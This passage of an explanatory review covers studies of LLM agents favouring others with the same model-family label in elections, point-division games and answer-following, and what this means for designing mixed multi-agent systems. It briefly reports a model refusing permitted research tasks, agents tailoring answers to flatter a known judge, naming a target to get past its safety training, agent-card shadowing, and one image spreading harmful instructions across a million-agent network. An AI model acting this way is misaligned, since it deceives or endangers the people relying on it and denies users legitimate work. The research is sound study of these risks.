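| Exclusion | 25 | 8% → 0% | 29.9 → 30.0 | 623,000 → 711,000 |

On average, groups with labels took 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens than groups without them, and their success rate was 81% rather than 96%. The figures for rounds and success leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which hardly any group completed. Including it lowers the success rate of groups with labels to 67%.

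The voting rules partly explain why a split slowed elections so much. In a group of nine with three equal families, a leader needs seven votes, so one family of three can block everyone else's candidate. Groups of nine with labels still elected a leader in 96% of runs, so such blocs usually gave way, but the elections took about three more rounds. A simple majority rule would probably have reduced the delay.

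### Were the labels really irrelevant?

The instructions for Leader Election said that the leader would be the group's only direct channel to humans and would pass on their orders. An agent could reasonably see that as a position of power and want a similar agent to hold it, although Del Giudice and colleagues describe their games as having no stakes for the families.

The agents may also have seen exclusion as a contest between families. The number of agents allowed to survive equalled the size of the smallest family, so that family could have survived intact by getting everyone else removed. The agents knew very little about each other, so a label gave them an easy way to choose a target. One agent proposed removing a "Gpt" agent to shrink that faction from three to two while the others kept three.

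In both games, the options themselves had labels. A Qwen agent that votes for "agent_3 (Qwen)" is choosing an option associated with its own group, much as the Republicans in Ehret and colleagues' experiment chose a picture of Trump. In the hat experiment, neither action was associated with either colour. The agents' split in these two games therefore doesn't show that they would also develop different habits when choosing between two neutral options.

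### A test with correct answers

Del Giudice and colleagues also tested the agents on 198 difficult science questions from GPQA-Diamond. The agents elected a leader as before, but each also stated its own answer every round. The leader's answer counted as the group's, so the group had a clear reason to elect the agent most likely to be right.

The agents still formed clusters that matched the labels. The match scored 0.28 to 0.40 with true family names and at most 0.05 without labels. Accuracy fell from 82% to 75% in groups of nine and from 72% to 64% in groups of 12. A group that elected nobody in time also counted as wrong, so we cannot tell from these figures how often labels led a group to choose a worse answer.

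In one run, a Qwen agent started with the correct answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one. After two Qwen agents sent it the wrong answer, it adopted that answer. The group then elected the first agent's choice and got the question wrong.

### What if favouring one's own group has a cost?

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) compared favouritism with and without a penalty for the agent in fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Voting for a candidate with the same label carried no direct penalty for the agent, although it could cause the whole group to fail.

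The main experiments used societies of eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. Each agent kept a log of what it had given and received, which also recorded everyone's group. Chen then had each agent make separate decisions about how to divide points, varying whether it could see the log, whether it could see the labels and whether it already knew the candidates.

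In the free version of these decisions, the agent had to give all ten points to the two candidates. In the costly version, it could keep as many as it liked. Chen measured favouritism as the points the agent gave to its own group minus the points it gave to the other group. The effect of the label is the favouritism that the label adds when the agent has no log, and the effect of history is the favouritism that the log adds when the labels are visible.

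| Model | Label, free | Label, costly | History, free | History, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models had a label effect above 3 points when giving was free. When giving was costly, the label effect fell in all twelve, and the typical effect dropped from about 6 points to 2. Under the same condition, the effect of history was between about 3.5 and 8 points in eleven of the fifteen models.

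Letting agents keep points probably makes the label effect look weaker than it is, because they have fewer points to give away. When Chen tested small changes to the prompt, agents that could keep points kept about four, and the label effect was about 2.6 points. If they would have split the remaining six evenly without the label effect, their own group received about 4.3 points and the other group 1.7. Their own group's share was 72%, compared with 81% for GPT-4.1 mini's label effect when agents could not keep points.

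History, by contrast, increases the number of points agents have available to give. Agents without a log kept 3.4 to 8.7 points, depending on the model, while agents with one kept at most 2.8 in nearly all models. Suppose an agent first keeps seven points and gives three to its own group, and later keeps none and gives its own group all ten. Its favouritism rises from 3 to 10, though the other group got nothing either time. Some of the effect of history may therefore come from greater generosity rather than a stronger preference for the agent's own group.

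### Agents copied what they had seen

Chen's scripted histories avoid most of this problem because they can change the direction of favouritism as well as its size. Chen wrote the logs of the ten rounds instead of letting the agents play them. In one version each group favoured itself, in another everyone split evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. The agents then divided points between two familiar candidates. The labels were hidden, and the agents could also keep points.

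| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

All fifteen OpenAI models favoured the other group when they had seen their own group do so. This is hard to explain as loyalty to a label. This also makes it less likely that the models simply repeated what they had read about human group bias, since people in studies of that bias usually favour their own group.

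GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points evenly when they played the ten rounds themselves. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet strongly favoured their own group after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. Opus hardly copied this favouritism, though it readily copied generosity towards the other group. Chen concludes that Astra kept splitting evenly in its own rounds because it had started that way and so had only even splits to copy.

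Labels mattered most when the agents had to deal with strangers. When Chen introduced two newcomers, one with each label, 13 of the 15 OpenAI models extended their learned favouritism to them. After Chen hid the labels and gave familiar candidates new names, favouritism dropped to about zero in 14 of 15 models. Agents could thus apply a group's customs to strangers, but only if they could see the label.

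Labels mattered less when agents had personal experience with a candidate. Chen wrote a log in which each group generally favoured itself, but one member of the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. With labels hidden, the eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured their own group. Showing the labels pushed some mid-sized models back towards their own group.

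Chen also gave agents logs in which they had moved to a different group. When the agents then chose between two strangers, 14 of 15 models favoured the one with their new label over the one with their old label. So the models had not learned a lasting attachment to one particular label.

These results are less certain for the smaller models. When Chen rewrote the instructions in plain prose, GPT-4.1 mini's history effect fell from 3.8 points to about zero. Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for the nine stronger OpenAI models. Chen ran only six of the tests on the three Claude models, with eight societies per condition.

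### How far do the two studies disagree?

Chen found that labels alone had little effect once agents lost out by showing favouritism, while Del Giudice and colleagues found that labels split every type of group they tested. But agents in the two games had up to 20 or 30 rounds to observe each other. A slight preference for the same label in the first round might have grown as agents saw others act on it. The design does not separate the immediate effect of a label from the effect of seeing how other agents behave.

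The two studies also used different models. GPT-6 Astra and the newest Claude models did not favour their own group unless they had seen others do so. Del Giudice and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so we don't know whether groups of the strongest current models would split in Leader Election. A mixed group might be more vulnerable than a uniform one, since Astra copies favouritism when others begin it.

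### Listening to one's own group

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested whether labels change how much agents trust each other's answers. They gave twelve open-weight models questions with one correct answer, showed them the same wrong answer from seven other agents, and measured how often a model switched from its own answer to the wrong one. Without labels, models switched in 13.3% of cases.

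| Groups | Wrong answer from own group | Wrong answer from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |

Labels mainly made agents less willing to follow outsiders, and meaningless colours did this more than the names of model families. Agents became more willing to follow their own model family and less willing to follow humans, but neither change was statistically significant.

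If agents pay little attention to what outsiders do, contact will change their habits less, as with the Yi agents that kept using "vel" when nearly everyone else used "sol". This could help groups keep separate conventions. But Soffer and colleagues tested single answers to questions with a correct solution, so their results aren't direct evidence about habits that develop over many meetings.

Most of the effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then followed a wrong answer from their own group 8.1% of the time and one from the other group 5.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% without labels. Reasoning did not prevent the split in Leader Election, where agents often wrote thousands of characters of reasoning before they voted. This is likely because reasoning helps a model find a correct answer, and Leader Election has no correct choice of leader.

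Some models also refuse to take part in such tests. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), gpt-oss-120B refused to divide points between two groups in about 24% of cases when it had no persona, but in only about 2% when the prompt gave it one. When it did answer, it showed modest favouritism. Because of the refusals, an average of only its answers would cover about 76% of cases without a persona and about 98% with one.

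### The test that nobody seems to have run

None of these experiments tests whether groups of agents with visible labels keep different conventions, and no other published experiment appears to have done so. Such a test would need labelled agents that meet repeatedly, choose among several equally good options, and are rewarded whenever a pair makes the same choice.

The existing experiments each lack some part of this:

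| Experiment | Do agents see group labels? | What earns a reward? | Do agents interact repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Giudice and colleagues | yes | one decision for the whole group | yes |
| Chen | yes | points, whether or not choices match | yes |
| Soffer and colleagues | yes | nothing, but one answer is correct | no |
| Naming games with language models | no | matching one partner | yes |

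In Del Giudice and colleagues' games, the rules also prevent two conventions from succeeding side by side. If all the Qwen agents always vote for one candidate and all the Gemma agents for another, the whole group fails. In a naming game, the Qwen agents and the Gemma agents could each use their own word and still be rewarded whenever two agents of the same model met.

But even recent naming games hide who is who. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), for example, agents meet under "full anonymity".

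Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) come closest to the missing test in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked sixteen models to name something, such as a letter or a city, and rewarded two agents for giving the same answer. Two copies of the same model matched 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people.

The researchers then changed what they told a model about its partner. In the main experiment, the instructions said the partner was another language model. Telling the model that it faced an exact copy of itself raised the share of matches by 1.7 percentage points. The increase was 0.9 points when the instructions said the partner was "another person". Neither change was statistically significant. But each pair met only once, so no convention could develop, and the agents did not belong to groups.

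Other experiments found that information about a partner helps less than one might expect. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that knew they shared an identity with their partner did somewhat better in games that reward matching, but not in games where the partners had to do different things. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents played a game with two equally good but incompatible conventions, and they coordinated worse when told that their partner was an identical instance of the same model. Even a label that tells an agent exactly what its partner is may therefore not help it predict what the partner will do.

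The result of a direct test might depend heavily on the options. If all the models already prefer the same answer, labels would add little. But populations of different models can settle on different words, as they did with "his" and "her". In that case, a model's name, unlike the hats, could be a useful clue from the start.

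## What follows for systems made of many different AI models?

Nobody seems to have tested whether agents with visible labels keep different conventions, but companies already connect agents that run on different models. Designers of these systems must decide whether all agents should share one convention and how much each agent should know about the others.

### Where agents from different developers meet

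Some of these agents work inside one organisation's system, where one model may write code and another review it. The organisation writes the agents' instructions, so it can decide whether each agent knows which models the others run on. Others meet in places that no single operator controls, such as shared codebases and markets. Anthropic, in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), expects such meetings to become more common soon and thinks they could come to outnumber interactions between people.

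Agents from different companies need a common way to find and address each other. One standard for this is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, IBM's own protocol merged into it in August 2025 and the first stable version appeared in March 2026. The news site AlgeriaTech lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the Agentic AI Foundation's backers. More than 150 organisations supported A2A by the end of its first year, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

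An agent that uses A2A publishes an agent card, a small file that other agents can read before they give it a task. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the required fields include the agent's name, description, version and skills, and the optional fields include its provider. Neither list includes the model the agent runs on. The provider is the organisation that offers the agent, as Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* explains, and that organisation may use another developer's model. Agents that meet through A2A can therefore often see which organisation offers a partner, but they learn its model only if the name or description includes it.

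Agents or their operators can also look for partners in a catalogue of cards. API Evangelist (2026), which built one, notes that A2A's documentation lists a curated registry as one of three legitimate ways to find cards. Such a catalogue can be searched by provider, so agents could use it to pick partners from their own provider, which would be a form of sorted interaction.

A card also lists the technical interfaces that an agent can use, in order of preference. This list is a better guide than the model's name because it shows directly which conventions the agent knows. In Goyal and Janssen's model, partners could recognise which conventions the other knew before they met, and the list lets agents do the same for message formats. The list does not cover habits such as when to ask for confirmation or which agent should act first.

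### Four possible arrangements

The earlier models and experiments suggest four ways to organise a mixed population:

- **One common convention.** Every agent has to adopt it, either because the designers prescribe it or because the agents agree through repeated contact. The population loses any benefit of local conventions, and it has no alternative in use if the common one turns out badly.
- **Separate conventions with sorting.** Agents have to meet mostly their own kind. They mismatch in the remaining mixed meetings, and the system loses much of the benefit of combining different models.
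- **Separate conventions and a shared one for mixed pairs.** Both partners have to read each other's marker correctly, and most agents have to follow two rules. The loss is the cost of the second rule and any mistakes in reading markers.
- **Hidden labels.** The designers have to remove model names from everything the agents read. Agents then can't use any rule that depends on a partner's model.

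The last of these concerns what agents know, so designers can combine it with the first. If the agents already have different habits, though, hiding the labels won't reconcile them.

The evidence for the four is uneven. Some of it comes from AI systems, and the rest is an inference from people or simple simulated agents:

| Arrangement | Measured in AI systems | Inferred from people or simple models |
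|---|---|---|
| One common convention | Groups that use one model usually agree on a label, but some mixed groups stay divided | People who mix freely agree on one name |
| Separate conventions with sorting | Pairing agents with similar preferences keeps several labels in use | Simulated villagers and players who chose their own shapes kept different behaviours |
| Separate conventions and a mixed-pair convention | Nothing yet | Simulated learners develop both kinds, but people with coloured hats nearly always chose one convention |
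| Hidden labels | Groups without labels did not split and reached decisions more often | People in the naming game agreed without knowing whom they met |

Experiments on a common convention also show that agents can agree on a label without fully sharing a preference for it. Saab and Abdallah measured how likely each agent was to choose each label and linked agents whose probabilities were similar. In nine runs with TinyLlama agents that remembered three meetings, all agents chose the same label in the final round of eight runs, but the links connected the whole group in only two of the nine. Such an agreement may be easier to upset than it looks, though Saab and Abdallah did not test this.

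*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports a small driving experiment on what happens when agents with different conventions meet. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. A third model described each traffic scene to both copies, and each copy chose an action. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%), while copies without the special training failed in 2 (5%).

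The experiment used an old model and only 40 simulations, and its designers deliberately trained the agents to follow incompatible rules. But it shows that the failure doesn't require a conflict of interest. Both drivers wanted to let the ambulance through, and neither had a good way to tell what the other would do. In real traffic, their location would determine which side to use, because a driver from India who rents a car in Ohio keeps right like everyone else. Designers can similarly tie a convention to the place or the task instead of the partner, so that agents don't need each other's labels.

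### An example with five model families

None of the studies calculates how much these arrangements would reduce payoffs in a system with several model families, but we can do so with the coordination game. Suppose that a large population contains five equally common families, each with a different convention, which requires at least five possible actions. Agents meet at random (e = 1), and a match gives a payoff of 1.5 and a mismatch 1. An agent then meets its own family in one meeting out of five, so 80% of meetings are between different families.

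| Arrangement | Rules per agent | Conventions in the population | Meetings that match | Average payoff before learning costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common convention | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.50 |
| Separate conventions only | 1 | 5 | 20% | 1.10 |
| Separate conventions and one for all mixed pairs | 2 | 6 | 100% | 1.50 |
| A separate convention for every pair of families | 5 | 15 | 100% | 1.50 |

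With separate conventions alone, agents fail to coordinate whenever they meet a partner who follows a different one. The conventions are also fragile, because each matches a fifth of all partners, so an agent loses nothing by switching. As soon as one convention has a few more followers than the rest, it becomes the best choice for everybody.

Sorting reduces the failures, but it has to be strong. If half of all meetings are random, 40% are still mixed and the average payoff is 1.30. The failures fall to 10% only if no more than one meeting in eight is random.

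With a shared convention for mixed pairs, each agent needs two rules, one for its own family and one for everyone else, so it only has to recognise whether a partner belongs to its own family. If each agent gets this wrong in one meeting out of ten, independently of its partner, both judge correctly 81% of the time. Two agents of the same family also match when both are wrong, because both then use the mixed-pair convention, but both are wrong in only 1% of meetings. Overall, about 81% of meetings succeed. A single convention for the whole population would succeed in all of them, since it doesn't depend on recognising a partner's family.

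The most demanding arrangement is a separate convention for every pair of families. With five families, that makes 15 conventions, ten for the pairs and five for meetings within a family. Each agent needs five of them and has to identify its partner's exact family. It also gets little practice with each one, since it applies to only a fifth of the agent's meetings, whereas a single convention for outsiders would apply to four fifths. If a sixth family joined, every existing agent would have to learn another convention, unless they used a single one for outsiders.

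A family's own convention is worth keeping only if it has some advantage. Suppose agents of the same family gain an extra t whenever they use it together, perhaps because a shorter message format suits their model, but lose k in every meeting from having a second rule. With random meetings, agents use their family's convention a fifth of the time, so it is worth keeping only if t is more than 5k. If half of the meetings were random and the rest were within the family, they would use it 60% of the time, and t would only have to exceed about 1.7k. Separate conventions therefore make more sense for families whose agents mostly work with each other.

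Real model families are not equally common. If one supplied half of all agents and the other four an eighth each, 69% of meetings would be between agents from different families. Using the largest family's convention in these mixed meetings would require the least learning, because half of the population would then need only one rule. The other half would have to learn a second, like the minorities in the earlier calculations.

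### Hiding model names

Del Giudice and colleagues propose that agents should see only what the task requires, such as a description of what another agent can do. The orchestrator, the program that assigns work to the agents, would keep a record of which provider's model each agent runs on, and could use it to route tasks and find the source of errors. Their experiments support the proposal for the groups they tested, which did better without labels.

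One objection is that models may recognise each other without visible markers. In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models texts written by other models, such as maths solutions, computer code and article summaries, and asked which family had written them. Many models recognised their own family more than 90% of the time.

Some of this apparent skill may come from a tendency of models to name their own family. On mathematics problems, GPT models recognised their own family with an F1 score of only 0.37, a measure that penalises wrong guesses as well as misses. Two of the nine models whose texts they judged were GPT models. If every model supplied the same number of texts, a judge that always answered "GPT" would score 0.36.

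Models were worse at recognising other families. They named the right family 33.8% of the time if the other model had appeared before their own training data ended, and 14.9% if it was newer. Guessing at random among the study's five families would be right 20% of the time. Models that reason at length did slightly better, so newer systems may be better at this. Still, style was a poor substitute for a label in these tests.

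Del Giudice and colleagues also looked for traces of style in the agents' messages. Messages from an agent's own family were slightly more predictable to its model than messages from other families, whatever the labels were. Yet the groups without labels did not split by family, so any differences in style that the agents could detect did not have the effect of a visible name.

Another objection is that names can be useful. In a second experiment by Choi and colleagues, one model explained mathematics problems to another, which then had to solve them. Telling the explaining model which model it was helping raised the accuracy of weaker solvers by up to 10%, apparently because the explanations became more structured, but strong solvers gained almost nothing. A description such as "makes mistakes in long calculations" might help as much as a name, and Del Giudice and colleagues' proposal would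 allow it, but nobody has compared the two.

Knowing a partner's identity can also help an agent exploit that partner. Choi and colleagues found that models could adapt their answers to the tastes of a judge they knew by name, and that naming a target could make it easier to get past its safety training. Hiding names makes both harder. This risk matters most where agents do not share a goal, a case none of the coordination games covers.

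Hiding model names in only some places may mislead a system's designers. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied groups of models that judge political statements and found that identity affected their judgements through more than one route, with effects in opposite directions. Hiding names on only one route concealed the true size of the effect. A company that removes model names from messages but leaves them in the agents' instructions could therefore wrongly conclude that names make no difference.

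### Identifying agents so that someone is accountable

If several agents together cause harm, it may be unclear which one was at fault and whether its user or developer is liable. Hammond and colleagues warn that responsibility can become so diffuse that nobody takes it, and suggest that identifiers for individual agents could help people monitor them and establish trust. They also see a need for records of which systems depend on which models, so that a fault in one model can be traced to everything built on it.

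Hiding labels is compatible with accountability, which requires only that somebody can trace an agent. The agent's partners don't need to know its family. Similarly, police can use a number plate to find a car's owner, while other drivers learn nothing about the owner from it. Del Giudice and colleagues in effect tested this arrangement, because the agents in their unlabelled groups still had individual numbers, and those groups did not split. Individual numbers also let agents remember who has treated them well, which the stronger models in Chen's experiments did even when they could not see the group labels.

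The solution works less well between companies, where there is no common orchestrator to keep the record. An A2A card shows the provider's name, if it lists one, directly to the agent that reads it. A company could have its own software read the card first and pass on only what its agents need, but sometimes they need the name, for example to know which supplier they are about to pay.

A name is also useful only if it is true. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where other agents send requests. The stable version of A2A lets providers sign their cards cryptographically to prevent this. A signature can confirm who issued a card, but it doesn't show which model will answer. Del Giudice and colleagues' agents sorted themselves by family name even when the names were false, so designers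 can't count on agents to notice a wrong one.

### Many local norms

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against giving all AI systems one set of standards. They think people will always disagree about values, and that societies hold together through practical arrangements for living with that disagreement. On this view, AI systems should behave as the community around them expects. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, and a single system for both has to be bland enough for the stricter setting.

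They propose four principles:

1. AI systems should know more about the situation they are in, such as the place and the roles of the people involved.
2. Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use.
3. Systems should keep adapting as they receive approval and disapproval.
4. Authority over all this should lie with many bodies at different levels, from individual users to regulators.

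The developer of the underlying model would still set basic safety limits.

This argument supports different norms for different communities, not a separate convention for each model family. Two agents that run on the same model may need different manners if one serves comedians and the other provides printer support, while agents on different models may need the same manners. A useful marker would show whose rules apply, and a model's name would be a poor guide to that.

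The argument also allows for shared conventions. The "stitches" in the quilt include traffic laws, courts and negotiating customs that let strangers deal with each other, much as a mixed-pair convention does. Of the four arrangements, Leibo and colleagues' view is closest to separate conventions with a common one for dealing with outsiders.

One reply is that most conventions between software agents don't involve values. Nobody's way of life depends on whether a message gives the day or the month first, so a community loses nothing by adopting a common format. But Leibo and colleagues doubt that people can reliably tell important rules from arbitrary ones, because a community may punish violations of both equally. Designers who want to standardise only arbitrary rules may sometimes standardise one that people care about.

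Some disputes, unlike the coordination game, have no outcome that both sides would accept. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. Neither side is looking for a common way of acting, and a second rule for outsiders would not help. Leibo and colleagues would leave such cases to institutions. They don't think this means accepting every local norm, because rules that protect coexistence would still apply to everyone. That leaves open who decides when a community has gone too far. Their case rests on human history and social theory, and they offer no experiments with AI systems.

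### Incompatible habits and shared weaknesses

Hammond and colleagues see risks in both diversity and uniformity. Agents with incompatible conventions can fail even when they have the same goal, as in the driving experiment. If most agents run on a few similar models, they may share the same weaknesses and fail together. They suggest using a variety of models to reduce the risk of shared failures, but this could increase the risk of incompatible conventions.

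They expect better communication to solve much of the first problem. If agents have the same goal, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because nobody gains by lying. The agents then need only a convention about who announces first. This fails when there is no time to talk, when messages take too many resources, when agents must keep information private, or when they don't notice that there is something to settle. Language models have not always made good use of communication. The labelled groups studied by Del Giudice and colleagues exchanged messages throughout and still took longer to agree.

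The second risk is easier to reconcile with a common convention than it seems, because different models can follow the same one. Five model families that share a message format would still make somewhat different errors. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* gives some support for mixing models, as its mixed groups reached consensus more often and were less inclined to flatter than uniform ones. The study concerned judgements of political statements, so it does not show that mixed groups are safer in general. Different developers also train their models on much of the same data, so five families may be less independent than they appear.

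A common convention can become a shared weakness. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, about 20 steps would be enough to reach a million. Such an attack depends on agents accepting each other's messages in the same way. Groups with different conventions might stop it from spreading between them, but a mixed-pair convention would give it a route from one group to another. No experiment has measured how much protection separate conventions would give.
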